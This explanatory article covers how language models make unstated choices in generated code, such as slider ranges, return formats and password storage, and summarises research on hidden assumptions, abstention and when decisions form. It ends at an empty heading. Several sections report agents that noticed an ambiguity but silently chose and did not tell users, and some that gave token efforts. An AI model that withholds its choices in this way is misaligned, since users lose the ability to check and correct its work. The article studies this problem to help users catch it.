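# How language models settle unstated decisions in the code they write, and what users notice

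## What a request leaves open and what the code must settle

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write working programs from a description in ordinary language. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) describes two groups who work this way. Professional developers use coding agents inside their editors and terminals. A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work with little step-by-step direction. People who do not program build applications by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. In both cases the description is far shorter than the program, and the model supplies the rest, which includes routine details as well as decisions that the user might have made differently.

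*SimStep* (Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a simulation to teach buoyancy "by showing hot-air balloons rise and fall". The request is clear enough that another physics teacher would know what to draw on the board, but a working web page needs much more detail than the request gives.

The teacher gave no range for the control that heats the balloon, which will probably be a slider. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="range"&gt;*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, a slider with no stated range runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 and starts halfway. The slider therefore has a range even if the model doesn't write one. Suppose the slider sets the temperature inside the balloon in degrees Celsius, the outside air is at 15 degrees, and the balloon holds 2,500 cubic metres and weighs 800 kilograms without the air in it. At 100 degrees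 the hot air can lift only about 700 kilograms, so the balloon stays on the ground at every position of the slider. It would need a little under 120 degrees to take off.

The teacher also didn't say how fast the balloon should rise. The code has to set how far it moves each time the screen redraws, which determines whether a full ascent takes five seconds or a minute.

The teacher also did not say which equation should drive the motion. In a physically accurate program, the surrounding air pushes up on the balloon with a force B = ρVg, where ρ is the density of the outside air, V is the volume the balloon displaces and g is the strength of gravity. The balloon rises when this force exceeds its total weight. A much easier program sets the balloon's height in proportion to the slider. The balloon goes up when heated in both programs, but a slightly warmed balloon stays where it is only in the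 first. A class that plays with the second could come away believing that any amount of heating produces lift. Kaputa and colleagues describe this sort of result when they warn that the request may yield an attractive animation without the causal relationships it was meant to teach.

Someone writing the page by hand would have run into all these points, because code has to specify each behaviour, while a prompt can leave it vague. Asking for a complete description would not help much, because "a requirement that settled every such question would be the program" (Mitsui, 2026, *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*).

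### Names for the gaps and the faults

An *underspecified request* is a request that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy equally well. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) represent such a request as a set of feasible programs that includes the one the user intended. Their opening example is a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and pieces of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote code that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

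That task comes from MBPP, a *coding benchmark*, which is a fixed collection of programming tasks that researchers use to score models. Each task has a *test suite*, a set of inputs and expected results used to check the program automatically. In the list example, the test suite contained the one fact missing from the description, so the model lost the point for a choice the description allowed. A benchmark score can include points lost this way as well as points lost to plain mistakes.

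A *hidden assumption* is a choice built into the code that the request did not state, that could have gone otherwise, and that nobody told the user about. The definition follows Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, who calls it an implicit assumption and sets three conditions:

- the prompt does not state it;
- the code behaves as if it were true;
- at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would give meaningfully different code.

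A footnote defines two versions as "meaningfully different" if their behavior differs observably on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out. The choice of the slider's maximum meets this definition, because the 800-kilogram balloon flies if the slider goes up to 120 degrees but never flies if it stops at 100, and the teacher's sentence allows either maximum.

The footnote is stricter than Wu's own use of the term. One of Wu's examples is a short function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Wu's list of its assumptions includes the decision to use a hash map (a lookup table) instead of comparing every pair. If the list of numbers has only one matching pair, both methods return the same answer and differ only in speed and memory. Whether the choice is a hidden assumption then depends on whether running time counts as behaviour. It certainly does when the function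 searches a table of ten million rows, but hardly does in a classroom animation.

A *dropped requirement* is something the request stated but the code ignores or misapplies. If the teacher's balloons rise but never come down, the model has dropped a requirement, because the request included the word "fall". *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, separates ignoring a user's explicit constraints from relying on hardcoded assumptions about the machine the code will run on. Dropped requirements are common. Mitsui cites CIFE, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with about seven stated constraints each, on which fourteen models had strict adherence rates between 39 and 66 percent. The constraints were all in the prompt, so none of the shortfall comes from hidden assumptions.

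*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classes a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and as implicit otherwise. Some implicit requirements are still obvious. Nobody asked that the balloon should not sink through the ground, but any reader would expect it, and a program that lets it sink is wrong. *TestJack* treats a behaviour as inferable from the prompt if most models implement it without being told to. This is workable for scoring a benchmark, but it is a weaker guide to what a particular user meant, because models may agree out of shared habit. In the list example, following the majority of Claude's answers would have given the wrong reading.

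A *silent failure* is a program that runs and looks right but does something other than what the user meant. Either fault can cause one. A hidden assumption doesn't always do so, because the model may well have chosen what the user would have chosen. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, uses the term more narrowly, for a repair that passes its tests but is still insecure. The study confirmed 170 such repairs in 1,030 valid runs of seven agent frameworks. These figures don't measure how often models make hidden assumptions.

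### From many programs to one

An *intermediate representation* can come between the request and the code. It is a readable description of the intended program, such as a diagram or a list of named properties. For the balloon, it might be a diagram with arrows from air temperature to air density and from air density to the balloon's motion.

Kaputa and colleagues, who designed a tool around such diagrams, say that models often put off filling in details until the last stages, especially the code, where they have to commit to particular values, logic or visual behaviour. Assumptions then enter the program without the user's knowledge, because no earlier step showed them. If these open points came up at the diagram stage, a teacher could read them there.

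This observation comes from a design paper that did not measure it. In the paper's evaluations of a system that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, teachers reported how usable the tool was, and a reviewer scored how faithfully the diagrams followed their inputs. Neither evaluation recorded the step at which each decision was made, so "often" is not based on a count. Part of the claim hardly needs measuring, because a diagram can show a slider without a range, but the page won't work until the slider has one. Anything still open when the model starts on the code therefore gets settled there. How many of those decisions the model could have raised earlier still needs to be measured.

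The same paper has a compact notation for the process. Write Ω(X) for the set of all valid programs compatible with a description X. Let P be the user's prompt, C the final code, and B₁, B₂ and so on the descriptions in between. Each step is supposed to leave fewer programs than the one before:

Ω(P) ⊃ Ω(B₁) ⊃ Ω(B₂) ⊃ … ⊃ Ω(C)

The symbol ⊃ means that the left set contains everything in the right set and more. A second quantity, U(X), measures how underspecified a description is, and it decreases along the same chain.

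Suppose the balloon request leaves exactly four points open, each with two options, and any option on one point can be combined with any option on the others.

| Open point | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the temperature slider | 100 °C | 120 °C |
| Length of a full ascent | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| What moves the balloon | Balance of forces | Height follows the slider |
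| Air inside the balloon | Changes colour as it heats | Stays one colour |

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 programs, all of them reasonable ways to meet the teacher's request. If the teacher adds a diagram that shows the balance of forces, 8 remain, and if the teacher then writes "up to 120 °C" next to the slider, 4 remain. The model's code is one of those 4, so the model chose the length of the ascent and the colour of the air itself. Without the diagram and the note, it would have made all four decisions.

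Real requests have more open points than this, and a slider can stop at far more than two temperatures. Even with four points, a model that independently picked what the teacher wanted nine times out of ten on each would get all four right about 66 percent of the time.

The sets of programs that fit each step nest only while each step narrows the one before. Suppose the first diagram had tied the balloon's height directly to the slider, and the teacher crossed that out and drew in the forces. Eight programs fit the old diagram, eight fit the new one, and none fits both. Being able to make such corrections is a large part of the reason to want a readable step, so the chain is better read as an illustration of how choices can narrow than as a rule that every project follows.

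Code that drops a requirement lies outside Ω(P) because it does not satisfy the prompt. A hidden assumption leaves the code inside Ω(P), though it may not be the program the user had in mind.

### Why an open choice is not a bug

Code has a bug when it departs from a standard that already exists, either by breaking a written requirement or by doing something no sensible user would accept. The balloon could have a bug if it moved a fixed distance each time the screen redrew. MDN's *Window*, a reference page on browser animation, warns programmers to calculate movement from the elapsed time, because otherwise the animation runs faster on screens that redraw more often. Most screens redraw 60 times a second, but 120 and 144 are also widespread. A balloon that took ten seconds to rise on the teacher's 60-hertz laptop would take five on a student's 120-hertz tablet. Nobody wants the speed to depend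 on the screen, so this is a bug even though the request never mentioned screens.

Whether the ascent should take five seconds or sixty is a different sort of question. Mitsui argues that such decisions have no correct answer until a person supplies one, since a competent practitioner might choose either. Richter and Papadakis assume instead that an intended program exists from the start and that the benchmark's tests record it. Both descriptions can be right, for different users. One teacher may have a one-minute demonstration in mind and leave the length out of the request, while another may never have thought about the speed until the balloon shot up the screen.

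Comparing the code with the request will not expose a hidden assumption, because the code does satisfy the request. Tests do not reliably expose it either. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers state what they want, points out that if the developer and the model both forget a case, such as an empty list, the tests pass and the code stays broken. Whoever checks the code needs to know what the user wants, and that information is in neither the request nor the code.

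### Human programmers fill gaps too

Brooker (2025), in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, argues that even before language models, almost all programs started from vague, incomplete requests in ordinary language. Brooker adds that programmers routinely build on other people's code after reading a short introduction and a few function signatures, and assume the rest.

People also guess wrong, sometimes badly. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a forty-year-old example about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The system engineers understood "controlled variables" as quantities in the reactor, such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers understood them as values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just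 after the computer had opened that valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

Human teams do have chances to raise doubts. Richter and Papadakis note that a developer faced with an unclear task can ask, try out alternatives or commit to one reading. Brooker gives the example of a programmer asking whether "daily average" means the mean or the median. Wu adds that conventional projects move from requirements to design to code, and that people may notice an ambiguity at each translation. A model that goes straight from prompt to program skips those chances. Shaw similarly objects that the direct route omits the step of showing that the technical specification faithfully renders what people asked for. Having that step doesn't guarantee that misreadings are caught, since human programmers turned the reactor requirement into software and the misreading still got through.

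Brooker is more optimistic, and sees the back-and-forth between a user and a model as the same conversation that software teams have always had. If the first attempt is wrong, the user corrects it and the model tries again. This seems right for the balloon that never leaves the ground, because the teacher will see the problem within a minute and ask for a hotter balloon. The problem is harder to notice when the balloon's height merely follows the slider, because the balloon rises and falls exactly as requested. Brooker concedes that, for programs where precise answers matter, it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong or that another correction is needed.

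## Why the model decides in the code and does not say so

A model that writes the balloon page has to choose a maximum for the slider, and it could add a line to its reply telling the teacher that the slider stops at 100 °C. An explanation of hidden assumptions therefore has to cover both why the model makes the decision in the code and why its reply leaves the decision out. Researchers have proposed several causes, and most of them explain one of these facts much better than the other.

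### Code needs a definite value

Code can't leave a value open the way a request can, because a program has to do something specific when it runs. A programmer can postpone a decision by letting whoever uses the function supply the maximum temperature, but the code must still do something when they supply none.

Software filled in details for programmers long before language models. In SQL, a language for querying databases, the developer describes the result and the database works out how to fetch it. That description is formal, so it determines which result is correct. When the request is in ordinary language, the model has to infer the intended result too. Meske, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) call this a shift from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference in *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development*, a conceptual paper without an experiment.

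The inference happens one token at a time. A *token* is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, one of the likelier tokens goes into the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. Wu's function that finds two numbers adding up to a target is short enough to follow in this way. GPT-4o's version had seven lines and contained four choices that the request left open. Here is a typical solution with the same four choices:

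```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(nums):
        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
        seen[n] = i
    return []
```

The function goes through the list and records each number and its position in `seen`. It stops when the number that would complete the sum is already there.

| Tokens | What they settle | What could have stood there |
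|---|---|---|
| `{}` on line 2 | The method is a lookup table | No table, and a second loop that compares every pair |
| `return` on line 5 | The search stops at the first matching pair | A command that saves the pair and keeps looking |
| `seen[target - n], i` on line 5 | The answer is a pair of positions | `target - n, n`, the numbers themselves |
| `[]` on line 7 | If no pair exists, the answer is an empty list | `None`, or an error message |

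For the list 8, 3, 5, 1, 7 and the target 8, the function returns `[1, 2]`, which are the positions of 3 and 5 because Python counts from zero. This is the wrong output for a user who wanted the numbers themselves, and it leaves out 1 and 7 for a user who wanted every pair.

Some points are settled more gradually than the table suggests. A version that collected every pair would normally create an empty list before the loop, so once line 3 begins without one, the function is already more likely to stop at the first match. The function's name also matters, because a popular interview puzzle called Two Sum asks for positions and promises exactly one matching pair. Python's default would have settled the last point even if the model had written nothing for it, since a function that ends without a `return` line returns `None`.

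Researchers measure how undecided a model was at each position with *entropy*, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token. If the model gave 70 percent to `[]`, 20 percent to `None` and 10 percent to a third option after the final `return`, the entropy would be about 0.80. With 99 percent on one token and 1 percent on another, it would be about 0.06. *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write hardware designs, found that over 80 percent of positions had entropy below 0.15. The few above 0.6 tended to be places that control behaviour, such as the condition that decides whether a step runs. Averaging entropy over a whole program dilutes the few tokens that matter, so *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) warns against it.

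Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which may differ from what the request left open. When a model puts 99 percent probability on `[]`, entropy at that position is low, even though the user still has three reasonable options. In the extreme case, which Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse, repeated generations all behave the same way although the request allows several readings.

### The usual choice

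The model learned its probabilities from a huge amount of text and code. When a request leaves a point open, the model tends to write what usually followed similar requests.

In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with questions about company accounts. Meta's 2023 operating income, for example, could mean the figure for the whole company ($46.75 billion) or for its family of apps ($62.87 billion). Each question in their benchmark has a default reading, which a non-expert would supposedly assume, and an intended reading, which a hidden note specifies. Given the relevant passages from the company's filing, GPT-4o gave the default answer 37.0 percent of the time and the intended answer 12.1 percent of the time.

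Those figures probably overstate the tendency, because the researchers excluded any question that a model without the note answered as intended at least twice in ten tries. Some of the labels are also debatable. In the Meta example, the default is the figure for the apps, although the question names the whole company.

Coding agents also choose silently when there is no usual option to fall back on. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) took 51 tasks in which an agent has to predict one column of a table. The researchers gave that column a meaningless name, added a decoy column with the same spread of values, and removed any hint of which one to predict from the instructions. In a bike-rental task, "count" became "val_1" and sat next to a decoy called "val_2". Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of runs.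 Because the instructions no longer identified the column, these were unstated choices, not dropped requirements. The agents went ahead even though habit can't have offered much guidance, beyond perhaps a preference for the column numbered 1.

So habit may explain which option a model takes, but it doesn't explain why the model doesn't mention the choice. Even the link between habit and the choice is inferred from how models learn, since neither study compared the models' choices with how common those choices are in the training data.

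### The missing steps

Wu blames much of the problem on models skipping design stages, and cites Mary Shaw's complaint that vibe coding (building software by conversation with a model) skips translating a description of the world into terms a machine can use.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 72 people write Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One of the two tasks was to write a program that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", which were not defined. A third of the participants started prompting right away. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also covered properties that must always hold, forbidden behaviour,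 edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. The shorter template reduced failures by 8.7 percent, and the longer one by 47.2 percent. The longer template reduced failures that the researchers traced to unsupported assumptions by 59.5 percent.

The lack of a design step doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since the shorter template also put a written plan between request and code, with a space for assumptions, and should then have done better. The benefit seems to have come from making participants answer specific questions, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have raised the same points. The tests also mix two kinds of fault. They partly reflect the researchers' own idea of plausible rules, so when code from the group without a template fails, the model may have made a hidden assumption. If a participant had written the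 rule down and given it to the model, the same failure means the model dropped a requirement.

An ordinary request also doesn't require the model to state its objective, its scope or the limits of its solution. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that a single answer follows one interpretation without showing that there were others, and proposes giving several answers, each labelled with its interpretation. Stoisser and colleagues studied what happens when the objective itself is missing by replacing the scoring rule in 61 machine-learning competition tasks with a vague phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent then couldn't know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

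Leaving out the objective lowered average scores by 15 to 35 percent. Depending on the agent, 5 to 18 percent of runs pursued a different but plausible objective, and 8 to 49 percent ended in a token effort such as predicting the same value every time. The experiment didn't test whether the agents would have done better if the prompt had made them write down an objective of their own.

Models do point out ambiguities when a step calls for it. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool that has the model list up to three ambiguous phrases before it writes any code, with two possible readings for each. In one test, 60 runs produced 172 phrases out of a possible 180. This is encouraging, but the count would also be high if models simply listed as many phrases as the tool allowed, whether or not they were ambiguous.

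### What training and grading reward

After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further with *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes answers like those more likely. For code, the score can come from a test suite.

Suppose the tests for the two-number function expect `None` when no pair exists. A model that writes `None` three times in ten scores 0.3 points on average. A model that asks what the user would like scores 0, because there is no program to test. Any guess with some chance of passing therefore scores higher on average than a question. Under this rule, adding a note that lists the program's assumptions does not change the score.

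Experiments, mostly on questions outside programming, support the idea that training affects this behaviour. They measure *abstention*, declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying that information is missing or asking for it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained less reliably than the models they were built from. When the researchers let one reasoning model think for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of questions and got worse on another.

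In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference across six model families, using material that included school maths problems with one number removed. They then trained small reasoning models with a reward that penalises any reasoning after the model has worked out whether something is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7 percent on average.

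Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used reinforcement learning on questions with a missing premise, and raised one model's abstention rate on such questions from 21.1 to 63.6 percent. They also designed a more elaborate reward. Its central part works like this:

| | Model abstains | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
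| Information is missing | 1 | 0 |
| Question is complete | −1 | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |

Let q be the chance that information is missing, and c the chance that the model answers a complete question correctly. Abstaining scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and answering scores (1 − q)c, so abstaining is better when q > (1 + c)/(2 + c). For a model that gets 90 percent of complete questions right, the threshold is about 66 percent. Under a plain pass/fail score, abstaining is never better than answering.

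For code, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real software issues from which the researchers had removed details. After a first round of training on example questions, the model often asked generic questions or asked about things already in the description. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to correct both problems. Models can evidently learn to ask. It is still only plausible that training on pass/fail tests taught coding models to leave assumptions out of their replies, because none of these studies compared what a model disclosed when trained with and without such tests.

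Benchmarks can push in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues showed annotators only the question and the passage, the annotators recorded the default reading as the correct answer 66 percent of the time. A benchmark built that way would have scored GPT-4o at 37.0 percent instead of 12.1, and its makers could not have told a lucky guess from an understood question. Even in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark about asking questions, the simulated user answers only the questions its designers prepared for and responds to any others by telling the agent to follow standard best practices.

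### How early the choice forms

A token near the end of a program may reflect a decision the model made much earlier, although Kaputa and colleagues describe these decisions as late and the token-by-token example makes them seem so.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for such cases in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it solved Python tasks. They searched for internal features (patterns of activity) that pushed towards a token the model hadn't written yet, then suppressed each feature and let the model continue. They counted a case as planning if this changed the next token and some of the tokens after it, and the expected later token never appeared. They counted it as improvisation if the feature only mattered immediately before its token.

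In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. A feature for the word "sort" was active before the model wrote its first token of code. Without that feature, the model started a different program, which failed the tests. Across 60 tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't clearly classify the rest. These results show that one small model can make some decisions before the first line and others at the last moment. The sorting example isn't quite a hidden assumption forming, because sorting is a choice of method in a task with a known right answer.

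Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, found signs of longer foresight in two larger models working as coding agents. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, to predict whether the code would pass its tests after later edits. The predictions were better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, though by then only slightly better on one of the two benchmarks. Some of this accuracy might come from activity that reflects how hard the task is, which requires no plan for the code. Predicting that a program will pass its tests also doesn't show that the model has already settled details such as the range of a slider.

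Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can also make a choice while reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent and barely affected the results.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between four actions. Before any reasoning, the action an agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. In the median case, about half of the reasoning came after the agent had settled on an action. So most of these choices formed during the reasoning, but well before it ended.

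Models seem to decide whether to use an external tool even sooner. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes detect the decision in a model's internal activity before the first word of reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. Choosing a slider's maximum takes little calculation, so it may resemble the tool decision more than a move that has to be calculated. However, none of these studies tested choices like the slider's maximum.

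*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the uncertain, high-entropy tokens in written reasoning are often the ones where the argument could branch, while fragments of source code mostly have low entropy. That would fit a model that decides in the reasoning and then copies the result into code. But *EARL* found branching points in the code itself, so the pattern isn't universal. Calling these decisions "late" is accurate about when the user first sees them, but the model seems to make only some of them late.

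### Signs of ambiguity inside the model

A model can settle a point early without registering that there was anything to settle. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models register ambiguity, using factual questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes of the models' activity before they began to answer distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97 percent accuracy. The researchers also took ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly and changed the activity of the neurons involved, which shifted the replies towards abstaining. The signal can therefore affect behaviour, although it had not led the models to abstain on those questions before the researchers intervened.

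The ambiguous questions typically lacked a time or a place, so a probe may partly have learned to spot whether a question mentions one. Details that a request for a program leaves open can be harder to spot. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates requests whose wording has several readings from requests that are clear but lack information. In the second kind, nothing in the wording points to the missing information, and a model can silently assume a value instead of asking. The balloon's slider is an example, because the teacher's sentence doesn't mention a slider.

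Asking a model directly gives much worse results. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models clear and ambiguous versions of coding requirements and asked whether each was ambiguous. Only about half of the requirements that the models called ambiguous really were, which is roughly the result of calling everything ambiguous. The models rarely located the ambiguity in more than 23 percent of cases. Models may have information that they can't put into a useful reply, or coding requirements may be harder than trivia questions. Because the two studies used different models and different material, we can't tell which explanation is right.

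### Noticed but not reported

Models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued. After the training described above, Gu and colleagues' model noted the gap in 77.8 percent of incomplete questions but abstained in only 63.6 percent. It therefore gave a definite answer in at least 18 percent of the cases where it had noted the gap.

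Agents do the same in other settings. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let agents ask a question. In some responses the agent acknowledged that the task information was missing but proceeded anyway, and in others it acted without mentioning this.

The best evidence from programming comes from Stoisser and colleagues' two-column tasks. At most 4 percent of the agents' final answers told the user about the choice of column in a way that would let the user overrule it. The agents had nobody to ask in this part of the experiment, but they were free to add a note. Some had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working and still didn't report the choice, which a claim about late decisions can't explain.

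This makes no difference to the teacher, because the slider stops at 100 °C either way, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. If the model only arrives at the number while it writes the code, asking it to report its decisions beforehand is too early, and it needs a step that makes it choose a range first. *AdaDec* (2025) found that the model tends to rank the expected token lower at positions with high entropy, and its method pauses there to pick a better token. A tool could also alert the user at those positions.

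If the model detects the gap but leaves it out of the reply, something has to prompt it to report the gap. Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and once these models detected missing information, they abstained nearly every time. For code, the equivalent would be a list of assumptions delivered with the program, which is what Wu's tool produces. A model that never identified the slider's maximum as a choice may well leave it off the list. Someone then has to find it by comparing different versions of the program, or by moving the slider to the end and seeing that the balloon is still on the ground.

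## Kinds of hidden assumption to look for

The teacher can easily catch the slider that stops too early by dragging it to the end. Most programs have many more places to look, so it helps to know what models tend to decide without saying so. Kaputa and colleagues divide these decisions into values, logic and visual behaviour, and the same categories can guide a search. On the balloon page, the top of the slider is a value, the rule that turns heat into height is logic, and the colour of the air is visual behaviour. Reading the code for numbers will reveal many of the values, and trying unusual inputs will reveal much of the logic, but someone has to use the page to check its visual behaviour.

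### Values

A vague word in the request usually becomes a number in the code. Onagh and Nayebi's participants wanted meetings within "typical working hours", and the program needed a start time and an end time. If a shop owner asks for a list of inactive customers, the code might contain `days = 90`, although another shop would count a customer as inactive after a month.

A number or fixed piece of text that is in the code but not in the request can be a sign of a hidden assumption. Many such numbers are harmless, like the starting value of a counter or the 9.81 in a simulation of gravity on Earth. It's quicker to pick out words like "recent", "large" or "nearby" in the request and find the number the code uses for each than to check every number.

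Some values in the code don't correspond to any word in the request. Wu describes a prompt for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token (a string that identifies a logged-in user). The generated code also raised an error after three failed attempts, a limit that wasn't in the prompt.

Other values come from browser or programming language defaults and don't appear in the code. A slider without a stated range gets one from the browser. In Python, `round(2.5)` gives 2 and `round(3.5)` gives 4, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. An accountant who expects 3 and 4 won't see this rule in the program, and will notice the difference only when they run a case whose answer they already know.

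### Logic in ordinary functions

Hidden assumptions about logic concern what a program does in situations the request didn't cover. Suppose a teacher asks for a ranking of four pupils who scored 90, 85, 85 and 80. The program could give them places 1, 2, 2 and 4, or 1, 2, 2 and 3, or it could break the tie alphabetically by name. In the code, these decisions often appear near `if`, `except`, `sort` and `return`. A reader who doesn't know the programming language can instead look for situations such as a tie, an empty list, a missing entry or two people with the same name.

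Wu sorted the hidden assumptions in 180 Python programs, averaging about 11 lines, into six categories. The signs in the last column are rough pointers and not part of Wu's scheme.

| Category | Share of tasks | Number found | What the model decides | A sign in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | 203 | What the function can expect to receive | An input that the code uses without checking, or a line that rejects some inputs |
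| Error policy | 81% | 166 | How the function signals failure | `raise`, `except`, or a special value such as `None` |
| Performance | 76% | 151 | Which method to use and what to keep in memory | A lookup table, a sort, or a loop inside a loop |
| Data format | 75% | 143 | What form the answer takes | Whatever follows the last `return` |
| Persistence | 4% | 8 | Whether and where the program saves data | An empty `{}` where you would expect a file or database |
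| Security | 3% | 5 | How to protect passwords and control access | The name of a hashing method, or a login that never expires |

There are 676 assumptions in total, an average of 3.8 per task, with two to five in each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most programs contain assumptions from several categories.

Wu developed the categories from 30 of the programs. GPT-4o proposed assumptions and labels, and Wu corrected and grouped them over three rounds. Input validation and error policy were the hardest to tell apart. A line that rejects an empty list counts as input validation if it enforces what the caller must supply, and as error policy if the open question is how the function reports the problem.

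GPT-4o listed the assumptions in all 180 programs. Wu and a second developer independently reviewed the 111 it listed for 30 of those programs. They agreed on the verdict for 110 and on the category for 88 percent, and removed two after discussion. This is good evidence that a second person can apply the categories. But nobody reviewed the other 567 assumptions by hand, and the developers judged only what GPT-4o had listed, so the average of 3.8 assumptions per program leaves out any it missed.

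Wu's list for the function that finds two numbers adding up to a target shows how easily that can happen. It has the four choices described in the previous section. Returning positions is a data format choice, and using a lookup table is a performance choice. Wu puts the other two, stopping at the first match and returning an empty list when there is none, under error policy. The list omits input validation, the most common category overall, even though the function only works if the target is a number. A target typed into a web page may reach the function as the text "8", which makes Python stop with an error.

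To find out whether a choice matters, a user can look for a *separating input*, which is an input on which two readings of the same request give different results. Here is one for each open point in the two-number function, including the one missing from Wu's list:

| Open point | List | Target | This code returns | Another reading returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions or the numbers themselves | 3, 5 | 8 | `[0, 1]` | `[3, 5]` |
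| One pair or every pair | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 8 | `[1, 2]` | `[[1, 2], [0, 3]]` |
| Lookup table or a loop inside a loop | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 8 | `[1, 2]` | `[0, 3]` |
| What to return if no pair exists | 2, 4 | 9 | `[]` | `None`, or an error |
| Whether to accept text as a target | 3, 5 | "8" | An error | `[0, 1]` |

Some inputs produce the same output under either reading. With the list 0, 1 and the target 1, the positions and the numbers are the same, so a user who tried only that case would see `[0, 1]` and couldn't tell which the code returns.

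The lookup table row is surprising because a choice that looks purely technical, and that the model may have made for speed, changes the answer. This list contains two matching pairs. The lookup table stops at the first pair it completes, 3 and 5. The double loop compares the first number, 1, with all the others before moving on, so it finds 1 and 7.

The empty list causes trouble outside the function. Suppose another part of the program tells the user there was no match only if the result is `None`. An empty list isn't `None`, so the message never appears and the program continues as if it had found a pair.

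### Why the rare categories can matter most

Persistence and security assumptions are rare in Wu's counts, mainly because of the tasks used. Wu took 150 tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, two benchmarks of small, self-contained functions, and none of these contained an assumption in either category. All 13 cases come from the 30 tasks that Wu wrote, partly to cover these two categories. About one in six of those 30 tasks involved a security assumption. Neither the low total nor the one-in-six rate is a good estimate for real applications, and any website with user accounts requires decisions about both persistence and security.

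The login system was less than a dozen lines of code. It stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data, gave out session tokens that never expired, and kept the list of logged-in users in memory. It would pass an ordinary test, because it accepted only the right password. But MD5 is so fast to compute that anyone who steals the stored passwords can try billions of guesses a second.

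A wrong data format often causes an error the first time another part of the program uses the output, but a weak method of storing passwords causes no visible problem until someone steals them, and by then the table holds real people's passwords. A reviewer with little time should therefore probably check stored data and access first, even though most of the assumptions will be elsewhere.

Using MD5 for passwords is closer to a bug than to a hidden assumption, since no informed user would accept it. Keeping logins in memory is a real choice, because it suits a classroom demonstration, where nobody minds logging in again, but in an online shop it would log out every customer whenever the server restarted.

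### Logic in data analysis

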